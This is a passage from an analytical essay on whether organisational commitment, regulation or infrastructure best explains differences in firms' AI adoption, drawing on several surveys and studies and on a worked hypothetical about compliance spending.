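Valtonen, Kokkonen and colleagues studied several manufacturers of heavy machinery in a February 2026 journal article, which the AI vendor OwnYourAI summarises in *Enablers and barriers to AI adoption*. They concluded that safety requirements, regulatory complexity, organisational capabilities and human expertise shape AI adoption more than the technology's maturity does. They did not rank organisational capabilities above regulation. They considered it critical that a firm can fit the technology to the rules it faces, its organisation and its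 people, so regulation is one of the things a capable firm has to deal with.

Yu and Talwalkar's short survey of earlier research seems to favour infrastructure more clearly. All ten papers reviewed cited problems with the quality or availability of data, five cited a lack of appropriate data governance and regulation, and four cited goals such as saving money or time. The five that cited a lack of regulation are hardly evidence that regulation holds adoption back. The number of papers citing a problem also does not show how much it matters. If every firm had equally bad data, every paper would cite bad data, but that could not explain why some firms get further than others.

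### Surveys and company records

Larger studies give the rival explanation some support, though few measure regulation directly. For *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*, Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 109, most of them working in Germany. Respondents rated how serious 14 problems were, including data privacy and false output, and the most serious was that AI tools have too little information about the project. This integration problem ranked first in a country with strict data-protection law.

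The ranking may still understate the effect of rules. When a company forbids staff to give its code to a cloud model, developers find that the model lacks context, although the cause is a rule about data. Neumann and colleagues saw something similar, as limits on what staff could enter made some licensed tools impractical. Felder and colleagues found that larger companies tended to ban public models and supply internal ones, while smaller ones worried about leaks but could not afford to host a model. The firms had much the same concern, but what they could do about it depended on their resources.

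The evidence on commitment from worker surveys is stronger. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that AI use is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they actively encourage AI. Their surveys covered the United States and six European countries, with about 5,000 respondents per country in each of two rounds (Sadun, 2025, *Discussion of Mind the Gap*). In the United States, 43% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in Europe.

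Differences in workers' characteristics, occupations, firm size and industry account for 55% of that gap, or about 6 of the 11 percentage points. Employer encouragement accounts for 80% of the rest, or about 4 points. That leaves only about 1 point for other explanations, such as Europe's stricter laws.

However, European employers may encourage AI less because they fear breaking those laws, and the calculation would then count an effect of regulation as an effect of encouragement. Bick and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they also found the link within countries. Two firms in the same country work under the same general law, so that law cannot explain why one encourages AI and the other doesn't, though rules for particular industries still could.

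Workers who use AI every day are also more likely to notice their manager's emails about it, so using AI may increase the encouragement they report. Asking employers directly, or using the answers of colleagues in the same firm, would reduce this problem.

### Whether success comes before commitment

Managers tend to put money into projects that work. If 100 firms started AI trials with the same budget, the trials might succeed at the 40 where the work is easy to check and fail at the other 60. The 40 would then triple their budgets, and the 60 would close the project. Two years later a researcher would find that every advanced firm was well funded and every basic one was not, although money had not determined which trials succeeded. The link between operational investment and performance in the American Census data could have arisen in the same way.

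The best reply is to measure commitment before the technology arrives. *How Organizations Use AI*, by researchers at OpenAI, Columbia and Wharton, comes close to this by using listed American companies' accumulated spending per employee in fiscal 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict which of them bought OpenAI's business product in 2024 and 2025. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows the difference in the probability of buying it associated with twice as much accumulated spending.

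| Accumulated spending per employee | All industries | Without technology and research-heavy industries |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, general and administrative costs | +1.4 points | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Research and development | +0.3 points | +0.2 points |
| Software | +0.6 points | +0.4 points (not significant) |

The points probably understate the real differences, because OpenAI included only a random sample of its listed customers to protect commercial information. The direction of the differences is more informative. Companies that had invested more in organisation, research and software before 2022 were more likely to buy the product later, and success with ChatGPT cannot have caused that earlier investment.

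An earlier date does not rule out a third cause, and the paper does not present the link as causal. Well-run, profitable companies may spend more on everything and also buy new technology sooner. The paper measures whether a company bought one vendor's product, so it is evidence about adoption more than maturity. Carmakers and telecom operators own a lot of machinery and buildings, and companies with a lot of both per employee were generally less likely to buy the product, as one would expect if the kind of work matters.

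Commitment is a weaker explanation for growth after purchase. Among companies that had the product by June 2025, the amount of text it generated roughly quadrupled by March 2026. Use accelerated in early 2026 at companies that had signed up at quite different times. If each company's own training and redesign had driven the growth, the acceleration should have come at different times. Better models or a change to the product are more likely causes. Commitment may explain why some firms are ahead of others, and general progress in AI most of the change in use from year to year.

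Causation can also run in both directions. A trial succeeds partly by luck, managers fund it, and the funding pays for connections that let the next project succeed. Commitment then contributes to later success, even though the first success came before it. To measure its effect, a firm could connect its teams' data to AI in a random order and compare connected teams with those still waiting. Large firms usually have to introduce such systems in stages anyway, so the experiment would cost little.

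### Commitment that researchers infer from adoption

Defining commitment to include sustained funding risks the same circular argument as the twelve-company study. A firm whose AI project failed and closed did not sustain its funding, so it looks uncommitted even if its managers tried hard for two years. Including redesigned workflows in the definition creates the same problem, because a firm at Level 3, where agents pass work between stages of development, has redesigned its workflow by definition.

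Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by using measures that do not involve AI. They could ask how much training a firm gave staff when it last replaced a major system, or whether it changed its approval steps at the time. The accumulated administrative spending in the OpenAI paper is one such measure.

Administrative costs are a blunt measure of organisational capital because they include advertising and executives' pay, and normally lawyers and compliance staff as well. A heavily regulated company could therefore score high partly because regulation made it hire people. A more general measure depends less on the outcome but is more likely to pick up regulation by accident. A study that recorded compliance staff separately would avoid this problem, and many companies could supply the figure.

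### Rules that pay for infrastructure or use up its budget

Regulation could raise or lower a firm's spending on integration. In a hypothetical industry, 30% of teams at an unregulated firm use agents. Every extra $1m a year spent on integration raises that share by 10 percentage points. Regulation directly lowers it by 8 percentage points, because people have to check more of the output.

| Situation | Integration spending | Effect through spending | Direct effect | Teams using agents |
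|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Compliance uses up part of the budget | $0.5m lower | −5 points | −8 points | 17% |
| Compliance pays for tests and records that AI can use | $0.5m higher | +5 points | −8 points | 27% |

A researcher who compares firms with equal integration spending will report that the rules reduce adoption by 8 percentage points in both regulated cases. The actual reduction is 13 points in one case and 3 in the other. If the rules had led the firm to spend $1m more on useful tests and records, 32% of its teams would use agents, a larger share than without the rules.

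There is some evidence for each case. A Finnish manufacturer in the heavy-machinery study said it could not test its software on physical machines and had to rely on simulation. Valtonen and colleagues found that simulation helped with safe development, validation and training, and reduced uncertainty about whether AI was reliable. A manufacturer that buys a simulator to show that its machines are safe can also use it to check AI. The British telecom rules described earlier, which require logs and checks on automation, may lead operators to buy tools that agents also need.

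In Lee and colleagues' experiment, managers who read about a general AI law moved money to planning, mainly from training and buying AI tools. The German software company's two-person approval rule would have used up staff time without producing any test or record that an agent could use.

How much AI can help a firm comply with regulation depends heavily on the form of the firm's compliance evidence. If a firm shows that it meets a rule with automated tests linked to each requirement, an agent can run them thousands of times. If it relies on signed reports and emails, an agent can do little with them, and people have to produce new ones whenever the software changes. Standards often leave this choice to the firm, and a firm with money and patience is more likely to automate. So although the rules can determine how much evidence a firm needs, whether AI can use that evidence depends on the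 firm's commitment.

A better test would compare teams inside one company. A carmaker's brake team and its phone-app team have the same top management and often the same budget process, so a difference in maturity would mostly reflect the rules, the harm a failure could do and the kind of code. Comparing the brake teams of two carmakers under the same standard would show more about infrastructure and commitment. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed three people at one automotive company, but they gave the company a single maturity level, so their results don't show how far its teams differed.
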